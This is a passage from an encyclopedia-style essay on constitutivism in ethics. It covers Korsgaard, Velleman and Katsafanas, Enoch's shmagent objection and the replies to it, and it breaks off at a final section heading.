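# Does Being an Agent Limit What One Can Aim At? Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas on Agency and Final Ends

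## Standards built into an activity, and whether they bind

Constitutivism is a family of views in ethics and the philosophy of action according to which some standards come with being an agent, and so bind anyone who acts, whatever that person wants. Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas developed the best-known versions, and all three are easiest to understand as answers to a view that goes back to David Hume.

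Hume's view concerns final ends, the things a person pursues for their own sake. If someone saves money to buy a boat, wants the boat in order to sail, and wants to sail for no further reason, sailing is the final end. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason cannot assess ends of this kind. Reason concerns truth and falsehood, and a passion cannot be false because it does not represent anything as being so. When a person wants a thing that does not exist, or chooses means that will not work, Hume thought the mistake lies in the belief. He notoriously wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Later Humeans usually add one norm, the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the necessary means to their ends or give up those ends, but does not restrict which ends they choose.

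A constitutivist can agree that criticism of an end has to start from something already in the agent, and that the universe contains no list of worthwhile ends. But she denies that everything in an agent's motivation is optional. If acting itself involves an aim, or commits whoever acts to a principle, then ends can be measured against a standard that does not vary with taste. David Enoch, in *Constitutivism*, calls the idea natural and attractive, although he is its best-known critic. If it worked, it would account for reasons for action without mysterious facts or a special faculty for detecting them.

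### What makes a standard constitutive

A constitutive standard is one that a thing or activity must be subject to in order to be the kind of thing it is. A house, for example, is supposed to give shelter. If its roof lets in the rain, it is a bad house, regardless of the law or its owner's preferences. Someone who asked why a house should keep the rain out would not understand what a house is.

Now suppose that the town council requires slate roofs. A thatched house breaks the rule but is no worse as a house, and its owner can sensibly ask why the rule should count. Or suppose that nearly every house in town has a white door. This is only a regularity, so a green door is unusual but there is nothing wrong with it.

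The other stock example is chess, which is closer to action because a game is something people do. The rules determine which moves are legal, and a person who moves her rook diagonally whenever she likes has stopped playing chess, rather than merely playing it badly. Checkmate, the aim of chess, works differently. A player must be trying for checkmate to count as playing, but she need not achieve it, and she plays better or worse according to how well she does.

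Most of the literature now uses Katsafanas's definition, which *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) sets out with the chess example. An activity A constitutively aims at a goal G when (i) each instance of A aims at G, and (ii) aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of A. A second principle is that if X aims at G, then G is a standard of success for X. Clause (ii) excludes goals that all instances of an activity merely happen to share. If every chess player had also been trying to impress somebody, that goal would meet clause (i) but not clause (ii), because two people could still play chess without trying to impress anyone.

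Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, records the worry that if someone must meet a standard to be an agent, then only perfect agents exist and nobody can be criticised for acting badly. The difference between aiming at the standard and meeting it therefore matters, because if the standard is an aim, a bad action can share that aim and fall short of it.

### The general argument

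Without the details peculiar to each version, the argument runs as follows.

1. Action has a constitutive aim or principle.
2. That aim or principle sets a standard of success for every action.
3. No agent can avoid acting.
4. So the standard has authority over every agent, whatever that agent wants.

"Action" here means intentional action, which a person does for reasons, unlike a twitch. Premise 1 is a claim in the philosophy of action, and the versions of the argument differ on it. Korsgaard holds that in acting a person makes herself the unified author of her movements, Velleman holds that action aims at self-understanding, and Katsafanas holds that it aims at overcoming resistance. Premise 2 is nearly a matter of definition. In support of premise 3, Korsgaard observes that a person who resolves to do nothing has chosen to stand still, and so has acted. Human beings, she writes, are "condemned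 to choice and action".

Any version of constitutivism faces two questions. The content question is how much follows from the standards of agency about which ends to pursue. The authority question is why anyone should care about meeting those standards. Making one question easier to answer tends to make the other harder. The less premise 1 assumes about action, the easier it is to believe that it applies to every agent, but the less follows from it about ends. If a constitutivist held only that agents try to take the means to their ends, premise 1 would be nearly undeniable, but a Humean would already accept everything that followed from it.

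### Enoch's shmagent

In 2006 Enoch published an objection to the whole strategy. It concerns only the authority of the standards. He is willing to suppose that the constitutivist's account of action is correct, and even that all of morality follows from it.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, uses the example of a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may well be the correct move, but that gives her no reason to stay at the board. The standards of chess bear on what she should do only if she has a reason to play, and that reason does not come from chess.

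Enoch questions whether the standards built into agency bind us any more than those built into other activities. He imagines a shmagent, a being very like an agent that lacks the aim or feature supposed to constitute agency. When a constitutivist tells it that nothing counts as an agent without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and asks why it should be an agent. It is happy to perform shmactions, which are very like actions but lack that aim.

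The constitutivist now has to give the shmagent a reason to be an agent. She cannot draw it from the standards of agency, because those have no authority over a being outside them. A reason from another source might persuade the shmagent, but then all other reasons would depend on one that comes from outside agency, and the constitutivist would not have explained where reasons come from. As Silverstein puts it, she has established only conditionals: if someone has a reason to be an agent, then she has a reason to do such and such. Enoch can allow that there may be an excellent reason to be an agent. He argues only that the constitutivist cannot derive it from the standards of agency.

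Invoking an enterprise wider than agency doesn't help either. Ferrero considers a constitutivist who appeals to "uberagency", in which agents and shmagents both decide which of the two to be. But anyone can then imagine a shm-uberagent who is indifferent to that decision, and the same reply works against any still wider enterprise. If Enoch is right about agency, no enterprise could be the source of unconditional standards.

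### Whether anyone can stand outside agency

Ferrero replies that the comparison with chess fails because agency, unlike any game, is inescapable. He means, first, that agency has the largest jurisdiction of any enterprise. People who play chess or practise law are also acting, and so is someone who has given up all such activities and is wondering what to take up next. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A chess player can step away from the board to consider whether chess is worth her time, but someone who considers whether agency is worth having is still exercising it, because she is weighing reasons for action.

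If the shmagent argues and asks for reasons, it is already exercising agency. If it takes no part in arguing or reasoning, it poses no challenge, and its speech matters no more than the same sounds from a parrot. Ferrero accepts that people can leave agency, as they do when they fall asleep or kill themselves. But a person deliberating about suicide is subject to the standards of agency for as long as she remains an agent, because she is trying to find out whether she has a good enough reason and, if she decides that she has, she must still take the necessary means.

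Enoch had anticipated this kind of reply with a second character, who admits that she cannot leave the game but plays it half-heartedly, without accepting its aim as her own. Ferrero compares her to someone who plays chess only because there is a gun to his head. He may make every move correctly, but he is only pretending to play, because he would cheat or stop as soon as it served him. But nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself something people do intentionally.

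This disposes of the shmagent as an opponent in debate, but it may not show that the standards of agency have authority. In 2011 Enoch answered that the step from "You inescapably φ" to "You should φ", where φ stands for any activity, is "not even the tiniest little bit" better than the step from "You actually φ" to "You should φ" (quoted in Leffler 2019, *New Shmagency Worries*). A man who has fallen from a great height cannot stop falling, but nothing follows about whether he should be falling. The philosopher Hille Paakkunainen imagines a game of stealing food from children that the player finds herself unable to quit. Her inability to quit does not give her a reason to take the food.

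Enoch also thinks it is a mistake to treat the sceptic as a person one has to catch in a contradiction. A philosopher who argues in a journal paper that writing papers corrupts the intellect may be a hypocrite, but everyone else who writes papers still has to deal with her argument. Similarly, agents might see no reason to respect the standards of agency, and it would be little comfort to them that nobody outside agency was asking for one.

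Leffler considers the complaint about "should" beside the point, since Ferrero used inescapability to show that there is no outside position from which to raise the question, not to explain why the standard binds. That is fair to Ferrero, who says that he disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. Ferrero also compares his argument with transcendental arguments, which philosophers have used to answer scepticism about the external world by appealing to the necessary conditions of thought. Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that such arguments show at most what people cannot help believing, not that those beliefs are true. Ferrero suspects that this limitation may not apply to practical matters, and adds that even the modest result would be a strong one.

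Perhaps it would. But if inescapability only blocks a question, premise 3 cannot take the general argument from "every agent has this aim" to "every agent ought to meet it", and the argument needs another premise. One could add the principle that having an aim always gives one some reason to pursue it, but that would give the food thief a reason too. The principle is also itself a norm of practical reason, the kind of norm whose authority constitutivists set out to explain.

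### Where the authority could come from instead

Silverstein defends constitutivism while dropping inescapability altogether. He points out that agency is easy to escape, for example by taking a sleeping pill. An agent can leave on purpose only by performing one more action, but that does not make agency inescapable, just as an office is not inescapable because someone has to do something in it, such as standing up, in order to leave.

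He then asks who is supposed to be wondering "Why be an agent?" Agents often wonder about it, when they consider taking a nap, choosing a general anaesthetic or jumping on a grenade to save their comrades. These are sensible questions, and an agent answers them by the standards of agency, sometimes concluding that she should stop being an agent. Suppose that action constitutively aims at pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately tend to miss it, so an agent might do best by that standard if she gave up deliberating for a while, and the standard would keep its authority if she did.

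Silverstein thinks Enoch's question fails because it has to come from a being that is not an agent. Agents have reasons to act because they can act on reasoning. A sleeper does not wake up for a reason, and it would be ludicrous to insist that he has one. Coining the word "shmaction" does not create reasons for shmaction, just as saying that rocks perform "ractions" would not reveal reasons for raction. The standard's authority therefore comes from what a reason is. On this account, to be a reason for action is just to bear in the right way on the constitutive aim of action, and anyone who accepts this has no further question about whether such reasons count.

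If that account of reasons is true, Enoch's objection fails, and Silverstein notes that Enoch himself allows that such an explanation might be available. The account is plausible if agency means little more than the capacity to act for reasons and discuss them, which is roughly how Ferrero characterises it. It is much less obvious if agency means aiming at self-constitution or self-understanding. Leffler exploits this difference by describing sophisticated shmagents, who deliberate, prefer some courses of action to others and explain themselves to anyone who asks, but who lack only the special feature that some constitutivist has placed at the centre of agency. It is hard to insist that such beings have no reasons.

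Silverstein answers that whoever talks this way is disputing premise 1, which Enoch had promised to grant. If the feature really explains how agents can act for reasons, a being without it would resemble an agent about as much as a game with no board, no pieces and different rules would resemble chess. This is correct, but it makes the authority of each version depend on its account of action, so a reader who doubts the account has no reason to feel bound.

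In a related objection, Evan Tiffany accuses constitutivists of relying on a thin notion of agency when they argue that nobody can opt out and on a rich one when they derive norms. Leffler replies that this begs the question, since a constitutivist may hold that the rich kind of agency is the only relevant kind. A constitutivist can take that position, but she then needs to argue for it.

Paakkunainen thinks that much of this dispute is misdirected, because constitutivists do not need a reason to be an agent. If such a reason came from outside agency, constitutivism would fail as an account of where all reasons come from. If it came from agency, the constitutivist would have to explain how, which she already has to do for every other reason. Finding the reason would not help her either way, so it is hard to see why lacking it should count against her view. Red objects are red because of how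 their surfaces reflect light, perhaps together with some facts about the people looking at them, and no further red thing is needed to explain this. Facts about agency could likewise make certain considerations into reasons, with no earlier reason behind those facts.

The argument seems sound, and it reduces Enoch's objection to a demand for an explanation. That demand is still serious. A move can be good as a chess move without giving anyone a reason to make it, so constitutivists still have to show why an action's being good as an exercise of agency is a reason to perform it. Paakkunainen accepts this burden and remarks that constitutivists had it before Enoch raised his objection.

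If constitutivists can answer Enoch, *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) suggests that their answer would also help Aristotelians. Its thesis is that constitutivism is fundamentally Aristotelian because it judges agents by a standard that belongs to their kind. Katsafanas and others have objected that Aristotelian ethics cannot explain why someone who accepts a moral judgement should be moved by it. In the paper's example, Leo agrees over dinner that a charity is admirable but sees no reason to give when its collectors knock. The paper concludes that whatever mechanism answers Enoch will also let the Aristotelian answer Leo. If so, the general replies to Enoch would defend an Aristotelian ideal of flourishing as readily as Kant's moral law, and the question of the standard's content has to be settled on other grounds.

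It may also be difficult to know when one has found the right standard, because agency, unlike a house, has no builder whose purpose we could check. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that widespread negative assumptions about disability distort judgements about which capacities make for excellent agency and which are defects, and so hide the possibility that some disabled ways of acting are compatible with excellence. A philosopher who bases the standards of agency on the agents most familiar to her may have found only a regularity, like white doors on houses, and mistaken it for a standard that every agent must meet.

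## Korsgaard's argument from taking means to acting on universal law

Korsgaard starts from the one norm that Humeans already accept, the instrumental principle, which says that people should take the necessary means to their ends. Almost everyone agrees with this principle, and philosophers usually argue only about whether reason requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks why reason requires even this much. She concludes that Humeans cannot accept the instrumental principle alone, because it would bind nobody unless there were also norms about which ends to adopt.

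### Why anyone should take the means

Korsgaard thinks that a practical reason must be able to move a person to act and must also guide her, so that she could go wrong by ignoring it. Empiricists in Hume's tradition can explain how reasons move people. A woman who wants to be healthy, and believes that exercise will make her so, tends to start wanting to exercise. They have more trouble explaining how she could go wrong. On Korsgaard's reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what she wants most, which is apparently whatever she acts to get. If so, nobody can fail to pursue her ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares norms that nobody can violate to the commands of the king in *The Little Prince*, who consults an almanac before ordering the sun to set and so is never disobeyed.

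Korsgaard's example is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections to live past fifty. He refuses the treatment only because he is terrified of needles. He seems irrational, but it is hard to say which norm he breaks. If his end is whatever he acts for, then his end is to avoid needles, and refusing the treatment achieves it. A Humean who denies that reason requires prudence has to accept, in Korsgaard's words as quoted in the blog post *Korsgaard 03* (2018), that "reason has nothing to say about what ends we should prefer". We can accuse Howard of neglecting the means to his end only if living past fifty is still his end while he acts against it.

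Hubin blames the doctrine of revealed preference for making the instrumental principle trivial. On that doctrine, a person's preferences consist in her choices or her dispositions to choose. A Humean can reject it and treat choices only as evidence of what someone values. Howard could then value a long life more than he minds needles and still refuse the injections, and the Humean could call him irrational. But the Humean would have to say that Howard should act on what he values rather than on the fear that actually moves him, and Korsgaard would count that as a norm about ends. Hubin thinks a Humean need not give a further reason for the values from which instrumental reasoning starts.

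Rationalists have the opposite problem. Suppose it is a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends, and Howard knows it. He still has to apply this fact to his own case by making an appointment. If he must first know a second fact, that he ought to apply the first, then he must also know a third, that he ought to apply the second, and so on. A desire to do what he ought to do won't help either, unless he is already disposed to take the means to satisfying it. So the instrumental principle cannot be one more truth that people apply when they decide what to do, since applying truths in this way already involves following the principle.

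Korsgaard's own explanation, which she develops from Kant, depends on the difference between wanting an end and willing it. Someone can want to be healthy and do nothing about it without being irrational. Korsgaard (2024) explains in *How We Can Be Free* that to will an end is to set yourself to cause it, and that the means are just the causes available to you. Willing the end therefore includes a commitment to the means. This makes the instrumental principle a constitutive standard of willing. Like other such standards, it can apply to a person who falls short of it, as Howard does if he wills to live past fifty and then refuses the injections.

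### Whether coherence is enough

So far nothing follows about which ends to will. But the 1997 paper then argues that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, and its abstract calls the view that practical reason requires nothing else "incoherent". Korsgaard argues that a person who wills an end has to stay committed to it when other desires distract her. For this she needs, in Korsgaard's words, "something to say to myself about why I am doing that", and having wanted it yesterday is not a good enough answer. A hard case for the argument is the person Korsgaard calls the heroic existentialist, who picks an end without thinking it good and stands by his choice. She replies that even he treats his choice as giving him a reason, and so accepts a norm about ends.

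Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, quotes this passage and disagrees. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books. He doesn't think the plan is good, or that resolving on it has made it good, yet he carries the books out to the yard. In another example, someone decides against her better judgement to buy a bottle of rum, and drives on when the first shop is closed and the second has none left. People can be very clever in pursuing ends they don't endorse. Keeping such an end while ignoring the means would also be irrational, so the instrumental principle applies to them even if no norm recommends the end.

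Wallace adopts John Broome's idea that requirements of this kind govern combinations of attitudes. If someone believes p, and believes that p implies q, it does not follow that she ought to believe q, since she might do better to stop believing p. Similarly, someone who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary must either intend the means or give up the end. Howard can comply equally well by having the injections or by no longer intending to live past fifty.

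Wallace thinks the forbidden combination is irrational because nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible. If Howard intends to live past fifty, he must believe that he can. If he also believes that he can do so only if he intends to have the injections, and knows that he does not intend to have them, his beliefs conflict. He could remove the conflict by fooling himself about his intentions, but Wallace thinks that would also be irrational, because people have ready enough access to their own intentions. This explanation does not depend on whether a long life is worth having.

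This seems to defeat the claim that nobody would have to take the means to her ends unless reason also required some ends. But it does not defeat Korsgaard's weaker claim, from 2024, that someone who has no reason to will an end has no reason to take the means to it. Wallace can agree, because on his view the rum buyer would be inconsistent if she kept her intention but stayed at home, even though she may have no reason to go out. So anyone who thinks people have reasons to take means, beyond the need to be consistent, also needs an account of reasons for ends. But it does not follow that reason requires any particular end, since someone with a good reason to go sailing may still be free to stay ashore.

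An account of willing also has to explain what makes an end one that a person has settled on, rather than just the object of one of her desires, and coherence does not explain this. Someone who dropped each end as soon as the means became unpleasant would never be inconsistent for long, but it is doubtful that she would be willing anything, as opposed to wanting one thing after another.

### Acting as one person

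Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, answers with a comparison from Plato. A city acts when its citizens decide something through their constitution. If some of them riot, the riot takes place in the city but is not the city's action. Likewise, a person has many impulses, and a movement is fully her action only if it comes from her as a whole. She is not a unified whole before she chooses. By choosing on principle, she makes herself into the unified author of what she does, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, had already held that an action is good when the person deliberates and chooses in a way that unifies her.

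The principles also have to be universal. Korsgaard argues for this by ruling out "particularistic willing", which means willing a reason for one case alone. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person who deliberates does not identify with any one of her desires. She steps back from it and asks whether to act on it.
2. When she acts, the cause must be her and not merely the desire.
3. Suppose that she wills a reason for this case alone, with no implications even for another case exactly like it.
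4. Then nothing in her choice goes beyond the desire. She has not even adopted the principle of doing whatever she desires, because that principle would cover other cases.
5. So nothing distinguishes her from the impulse of the moment, and over time she is only a series of impulses.
6. So anyone who acts must will her maxim as universal.

Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, quotes Korsgaard's phrase for what would be left of such a person, "a mere heap". The universality Korsgaard has in mind can be provisional. If someone leaves a party because she is tired, she is committed to counting tiredness as a reason to leave the next one. She can still stay for a friend's farewell, but only if she regards the farewell as a relevant difference.

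Critics of step 1 object that it puts desires outside practical reason, and that desires could then have no bearing on what to do. Pendlebury replies in *The Kantian's Desire* that a desire can originate outside reason and still get its weight in deliberation from reason.

Step 5 is more vulnerable. Wallace, discussing an earlier statement of the argument, agrees that a choice belongs to an agent only if she could fail to follow through on it, and that its content must therefore be somewhat general. But he thinks a plan is general enough. The man who resolves to burn all his roommate's books would fail if he forgot the cookbooks, which is enough to distinguish his resolution from a passing burst of spite. He need not accept any principle that justifies burning books, now or on similar occasions. If Wallace is right, unity over time requires plans and some persistence in carrying them out,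 and a Humean can allow for both.

*How We Can Be Free* argues for universality differently, using an argument Korsgaard reconstructs from Kant's *Groundwork*. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. A rational will cannot regard anything outside itself as determining what it does, so its law must be its own. If no more basic law supplies the content, the only requirement left is to act on principles that have the form of a law. A Humean may object that this law could just be a law of psychology. Korsgaard replies by imagining a device in your brain that programs every decision you make today. Trying to second-guess the device cannot help you decide whether to work or go shopping, and to do anything at all you must decide as if you were free. That is true of deliberation, but it seems to show how people must think of themselves while deciding rather than what they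 are.

### From universal law to the moral law

A universal maxim need not be a moral one. In an example from *Self-Constitution*, two people want the same object, and one of them thinks this gives her a reason to shoot the other. If her maxim is universal, she must admit that he has just as good a reason to shoot her. She can admit this, conclude that they are at war, and try to shoot first.

Korsgaard responds by denying that reasons are private. A private reason has force only for the person who has it. If reasons are public, they also have force for other people, so the man's reason to stay alive counts in the woman's own deliberation, and she can will only a maxim that she could accept from both his position and hers.

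Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* supports this with Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only its speaker could understand. She thinks that reasons can be shared in the same way as meanings, and that people ordinarily treat them this way. When a student says that she can't meet at three because she has a class, her teacher suggests another time rather than asking why her class should matter to him. *Self-Constitution* adds that a person is related to her future self much as she is to other people. If she decides today to do something on Friday, she will carry out that decision only if she still respects today's reason on Friday, so she needs reasons that can be shared even when she is deciding only for herself.

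A critic might say, with some justice, that neither argument settles the matter. The teacher can understand why the class is a reason for the student without its being a reason for him, and he may suggest another time only because he wants the meeting. A person's future self also inherits her memories and projects, while strangers do not. In 2024 Korsgaard said that Kant still had to prove the connection between autonomy and morality, and she made her own conclusion there conditional on it.

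Korsgaard has a second argument, based on value. Anyone who pursues an end treats it as good, and Korsgaard thinks they thereby credit their own power of choice with making it good. They must then credit other people's power of choice in the same way. Andrea Sangiovanni objects that this takes the value of rationality for granted, and Paul Guyer objects that one can still ask why anyone should care about being rational. In *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value in Light of Sangiovanni*, Erkan (2025) tries to avoid these objections by making Korsgaard's conception of autonomy weakly substantive and relational. This change concerns the value of choosing, so it does not repair the argument against particularistic willing.

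Even if one of the two routes works, the moral law assesses maxims rather than individual ends. A maxim's basic form, as Erkan notes, is doing a certain act to promote a certain end. In Kant's example, someone makes a promise he does not intend to keep in order to get a loan. He cannot will this as a universal law, because if everybody did it, nobody would believe such promises. There is nothing wrong with his end of getting money, and he could will a maxim of working overtime for it. An end is excluded altogether only if no maxim containing it can be universal, as is presumably true of enslaving other people. The moral law can also require an end. If a maxim of never helping anyone is impermissible, everyone must have helping others as an end to some degree.

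Korsgaard insists that the categorical imperative is formal in this sense. A utilitarian can derive duties from the principle of utility by adding facts about what makes people happy, but the categorical imperative only specifies what a principle must be like to count as a fundamental law. It therefore permits a great many final ends, including sailing. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) also takes the constraint to fall on the form of the maxim, and questions whether her account gives her good reason to reject consequentialist morality.

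### The consistent villain

In a reply to the 1992 lectures, G. A. Cohen described a mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels bound by it to do terrible things. Korsgaard conceded that his obligation is real, but she thought that if he kept asking why he should care about his code, he would arrive at the value of his own humanity, and from there at a deeper obligation to give up his way of life. This answer relies on the route through value, so Guyer's question applies to it too.

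Allan Gibbard's Caligula is a harder case for Korsgaard. He wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible, has no inconsistent beliefs, and is content for everyone else to act on the same maxim, so requiring his maxim to be universal does not rule it out. Korsgaard has to say that his victims' reasons to avoid pain are also reasons for him, and that he overlooks them. If the arguments for public reasons fail, he violates no standard of agency that she has established.

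In a footnote that Korsgaard quotes, Kant allows for a supremely rational being who works out how to get the greatest sum of what it is inclined towards without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. Korsgaard considers this a mistake, because she thinks that the hypothetical and categorical imperatives have the same source. On her view, agents make their actions effective by following the instrumental principle, and the effects count as their own because they also follow a principle they chose themselves. But Kant's being could apparently choose the principle of getting the greatest sum, and could let everyone else choose it too.

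### How bad action is possible

The argument faces a difficulty even if the villain is wrong. If conforming to the moral law is what makes a movement an action, it is unclear how anyone could act badly. Part of the answer is that something can be subject to a standard and fail to meet it, like a house with a leaking roof. Korsgaard adds that both unity and action come in degrees. Plato's *Republic* describes souls ruled by honour, by money, by whichever desire comes next, and by a single obsession. Each has a constitution of a sort, so each can act, but it is less unified than a just soul and may lose its unity under pressure. In Korsgaard's more recent version, bad people also act on a law that they choose, or at least allow to determine what they do. They put self-love above morality, and because nobody can make that principle wholly her own, outside influences partly cause their choice.

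In *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Kahn doubts that defective agency amounts to wrongdoing. One of Korsgaard's examples of defective agency is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who lets Emma make up her mind for her. Kahn argues that two of Korsgaard's central arguments for autonomy fail to show that someone who lives like this acts wrongly. Harriet may be less of an agent than she could be, but that seems more like a misfortune than a vice.

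The soul with a single obsession raises the reverse problem. Caligula may well be more single-minded than most decent people, who dither and give in to temptation. If unity were just single-mindedness, his actions would be better as actions than theirs. Korsgaard replies that an obsession dominates a person without governing on behalf of the whole, as a tyrant can hold a city together without giving it a constitution. This puts Caligula back at the bottom of the scale. But the distinction between governing and dominating already sounds like a standard of justice, so someone who doubted that agency requires justice would want Korsgaard to derive that distinction from unity first.

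## Velleman on self-understanding and Katsafanas on overcoming resistance

Korsgaard holds that a principle is part of what action is, whereas David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas hold that an aim is. As Singh notes in *What's in an Aim?*, both take this aim to be a goal that every action has in addition to whatever the agent is after on that occasion. Tubert (2010), in *Constitutive Arguments*, illustrates the difference with the law of non-contradiction. Korsgaard holds that anyone who has beliefs is thereby committed to the law. Velleman holds that beliefs aim at truth, and that the law matters because people who contradict themselves are sure to miss that aim. An aim also lets us rank actions by how close they come to the goal, whereas a principle mostly lets us sort them into permitted and forbidden.

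### The aim of belief

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, starts from belief because its aim is easier to see. Someone who believes that it is raining regards this as true, but so, in a way, does someone who assumes it for the sake of argument or imagines it in a daydream. Velleman thinks these attitudes differ in purpose. People assume something to explore a possibility, imagine it to stir or satisfy their desires, and believe it when they accept it in order to get the truth right. A believer need not care about the truth himself, because the aim may belong to the mechanisms that form and revise his beliefs. A novelist can try to convince himself that his book is good, whether or not it is, but the process he is trying to rig still aims at truth.

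Evidence is a reason to believe because belief aims at truth. Wet pavements, for example, are a reason to believe that it has rained because they indicate that it has. Someone with no inclination to accept what seems true on a topic has no beliefs about it, so he isn't being irrational about it. Reasons for belief therefore depend on an inclination, but one that every believer has. Velleman wants reasons for action to work in the same way. That would settle an old dispute between philosophers who think that a person's reasons depend on what she happens to want and those who think that some reasons apply to her regardless.

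Velleman needs an aim with definite content. Nobody could play a game knowing only that the object is to win. Saying that practical reasoning aims at the right thing to do is equally useless if "right" just means whatever counts as success. Velleman also rejects the ancient doctrine that all action aims at the good. The doctrine is empty if "good" means whatever the agent is after. If "good" means something more definite, the doctrine implies that people who knowingly pursue bad ends are not acting, and Velleman thinks they are.

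### From conscious control to making sense

Suppose a child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out to catch it before you have quite noticed that it is falling. The movement has a goal, but it isn't fully your action. If an older child holds up the glass and calls to you to catch it, you make the same movement intentionally. Both catches have the goal of saving the glass, so having that goal can't be what makes the second one an action. Velleman argues that the second catch is an action because it is under your conscious control. You put out your hand because you have accepted that you are going to catch the glass, whereas the first time you find out what you are doing by seeing yourself do it.

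To explain how accepting that you will do something could get you to do it, Velleman posits an inclination to be in conscious control of your next move. This inclination keeps you from acting on your other motives until you have settled what you will do, and then reinforces the motive you have settled on. In 1996 he therefore identified the constitutive aim with autonomy. He did not think of this aim as an end of any kind, final or otherwise. An end is something an agent has in view, so only an agent can have one, and the constitutive aim is what makes a creature an agent.

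Velleman soon disowned the last pages of the article as "unworkable" in the introduction to a 2000 book of the same title, where he described the aim as making sense of what one does. People also say that an action "makes sense" when they mean that there is good reason for it, and on that reading the theory would be circular. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) explains that he means the sense in which a scientist makes sense of an eclipse. The agent wants to know what he is doing under a description that also explains why he is doing it. A reason for an action is a consideration in light of which the action would make sense to him in this way, and a reason against it makes the action harder to understand. For example, if you know that you don't need shoes, it is harder to understand why you are shopping for them.

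By the time of *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman was describing the aim as self-understanding, and he compared the agent to an actor who improvises the part of himself. He says such a person tries to act in ways that people can understand as the effects of his motives, habits and other characteristics. His descriptions of the aim are compatible, since he thinks people control their behaviour by knowing what they are doing, but the later ones seem to require more. A man who touches every lamp post on his way home may consciously control his behaviour and still have no idea why he does it.

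### Refusing a glass of wine

Velleman gives "Because I don't drink" as an everyday reason for turning down wine. Suppose that Nora gave up alcohol years ago, and her host offers her a glass of red. She likes the smell and would enjoy the taste, so she has a motive for accepting. She is also used to refusing, and a little proud of it. Her drive towards self-understanding only holds her back until she has a description of what she is about to do, and in itself favours neither drinking nor abstaining. "Having a glass because I like wine" is a partial explanation, but she would still wonder why she was drinking tonight after refusing for years. "Saying no, because I don't drink" leaves no such puzzle, so she accepts that she will say no, and the drive now supports her habit against her liking for wine. If she had given up alcohol only while she was pregnant, it might have made more sense to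 accept the wine.

Velleman points out that people often give reasons like Nora's with no further goal in mind. A person might whistle because she is happy, or worry about a man's problems because she is his friend. A Humean could attribute an instrumental reason to Nora, such as protecting her health, but Velleman thinks it is a prejudice to insist on explaining all such reasons in terms of means and ends. His account does seem to fit these cases better than the Humean one.

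It also has an awkward consequence for Nora's neighbour at the table, who has drunk too much every night for years. Nothing would make more sense to him, or to anyone who knows him, than another glass. Velleman could reply that the neighbour has other characteristics, such as love for his children, and that stopping would make sense in light of them. That may be true, but whether he has such characteristics depends on what he in particular is like, not on his being an agent.

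Phil Clark doubts that there is a general aim of making sense. A person may aim to make sense in cooking shrimp Alfredo, and later aim to make sense in doing something else. Each action would then have its own standard, and no standard would apply to them all. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, answers that someone still choosing between actions cannot yet have an aim specific to one of them, so he must be guided by the aim of doing whichever makes more sense.

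This is a good reply, but it shows how modest the aim is. Agents aim to do a thing only if it makes sense, not to do as many intelligible things as they can, just as rational believers don't aim to accumulate truths. They must have some other motive for doing the thing, so all their final ends come from a source other than this aim.

### Setiya's objection

Kieran Setiya thinks that people can act intentionally without aiming at self-understanding. In *Explaining action* (2003), and later in his book *Reasons without Rationalism*, he agrees with Velleman that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves, and that when they act for a reason, they take it to explain the action, not to justify it. But he thinks none of this requires a desire for self-knowledge. On his account, when someone goes for a walk because the weather is fine, she is in a single state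 that is both a belief that she is walking for that reason and something like a desire, since it moves her to walk. If that is what an intention is, an agent could lack the drive Velleman describes and still do everything that other people do. Setiya concludes that the nature of action yields no standards for practical reasoning, and that good practical reasoning is just the reasoning of someone with a good character.

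Silverstein (2010), in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, replies that Setiya names the puzzle without solving it. Most beliefs do not motivate action, so if a few do, there ought to be an explanation, and a drive to understand one's own behaviour would provide one. Silverstein adds that Velleman uses the same drive to explain other things, including how several people can share an intention and why the future seems open to someone making up her mind.

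All this makes Velleman's hypothesis worth taking seriously, and he says his arguments show no more than that. But constitutivism requires more, because even if the drive towards self-understanding is what lets human beings act on beliefs about themselves, another creature might do so in some other way, and Setiya's agent would then be possible. Velleman could deny that such a creature performs full-blooded actions, the only ones he tries to analyse. Alfred Mele has complained about this restriction, and Velleman replies that the hardest problems lie in the paradigm cases. That is a reason to study those cases first, but the more narrowly he uses the word "action", the more of what people do intentionally will fall outside his standard.

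Velleman has also revised his account of why an agent should care about making sense. He used to allow that the aim might belong to some system inside the agent. In response to Nadeem Hussain, he admitted that a person could then deplore the aim, just as he might deplore the system that makes his palms sweat in unfamiliar company. He now says that the drive to understand is, functionally speaking, the agent, because it is at work whenever the agent reflects on anything, including the drive itself. He concedes that being unable to step back from a drive is not the same as approving of it. He suggests that people who are already trying to make sense adopt making sense as a norm because doing so makes them easier to understand. This recommends the norm only to people who already care about being intelligible.

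### Whether a wicked life can make sense

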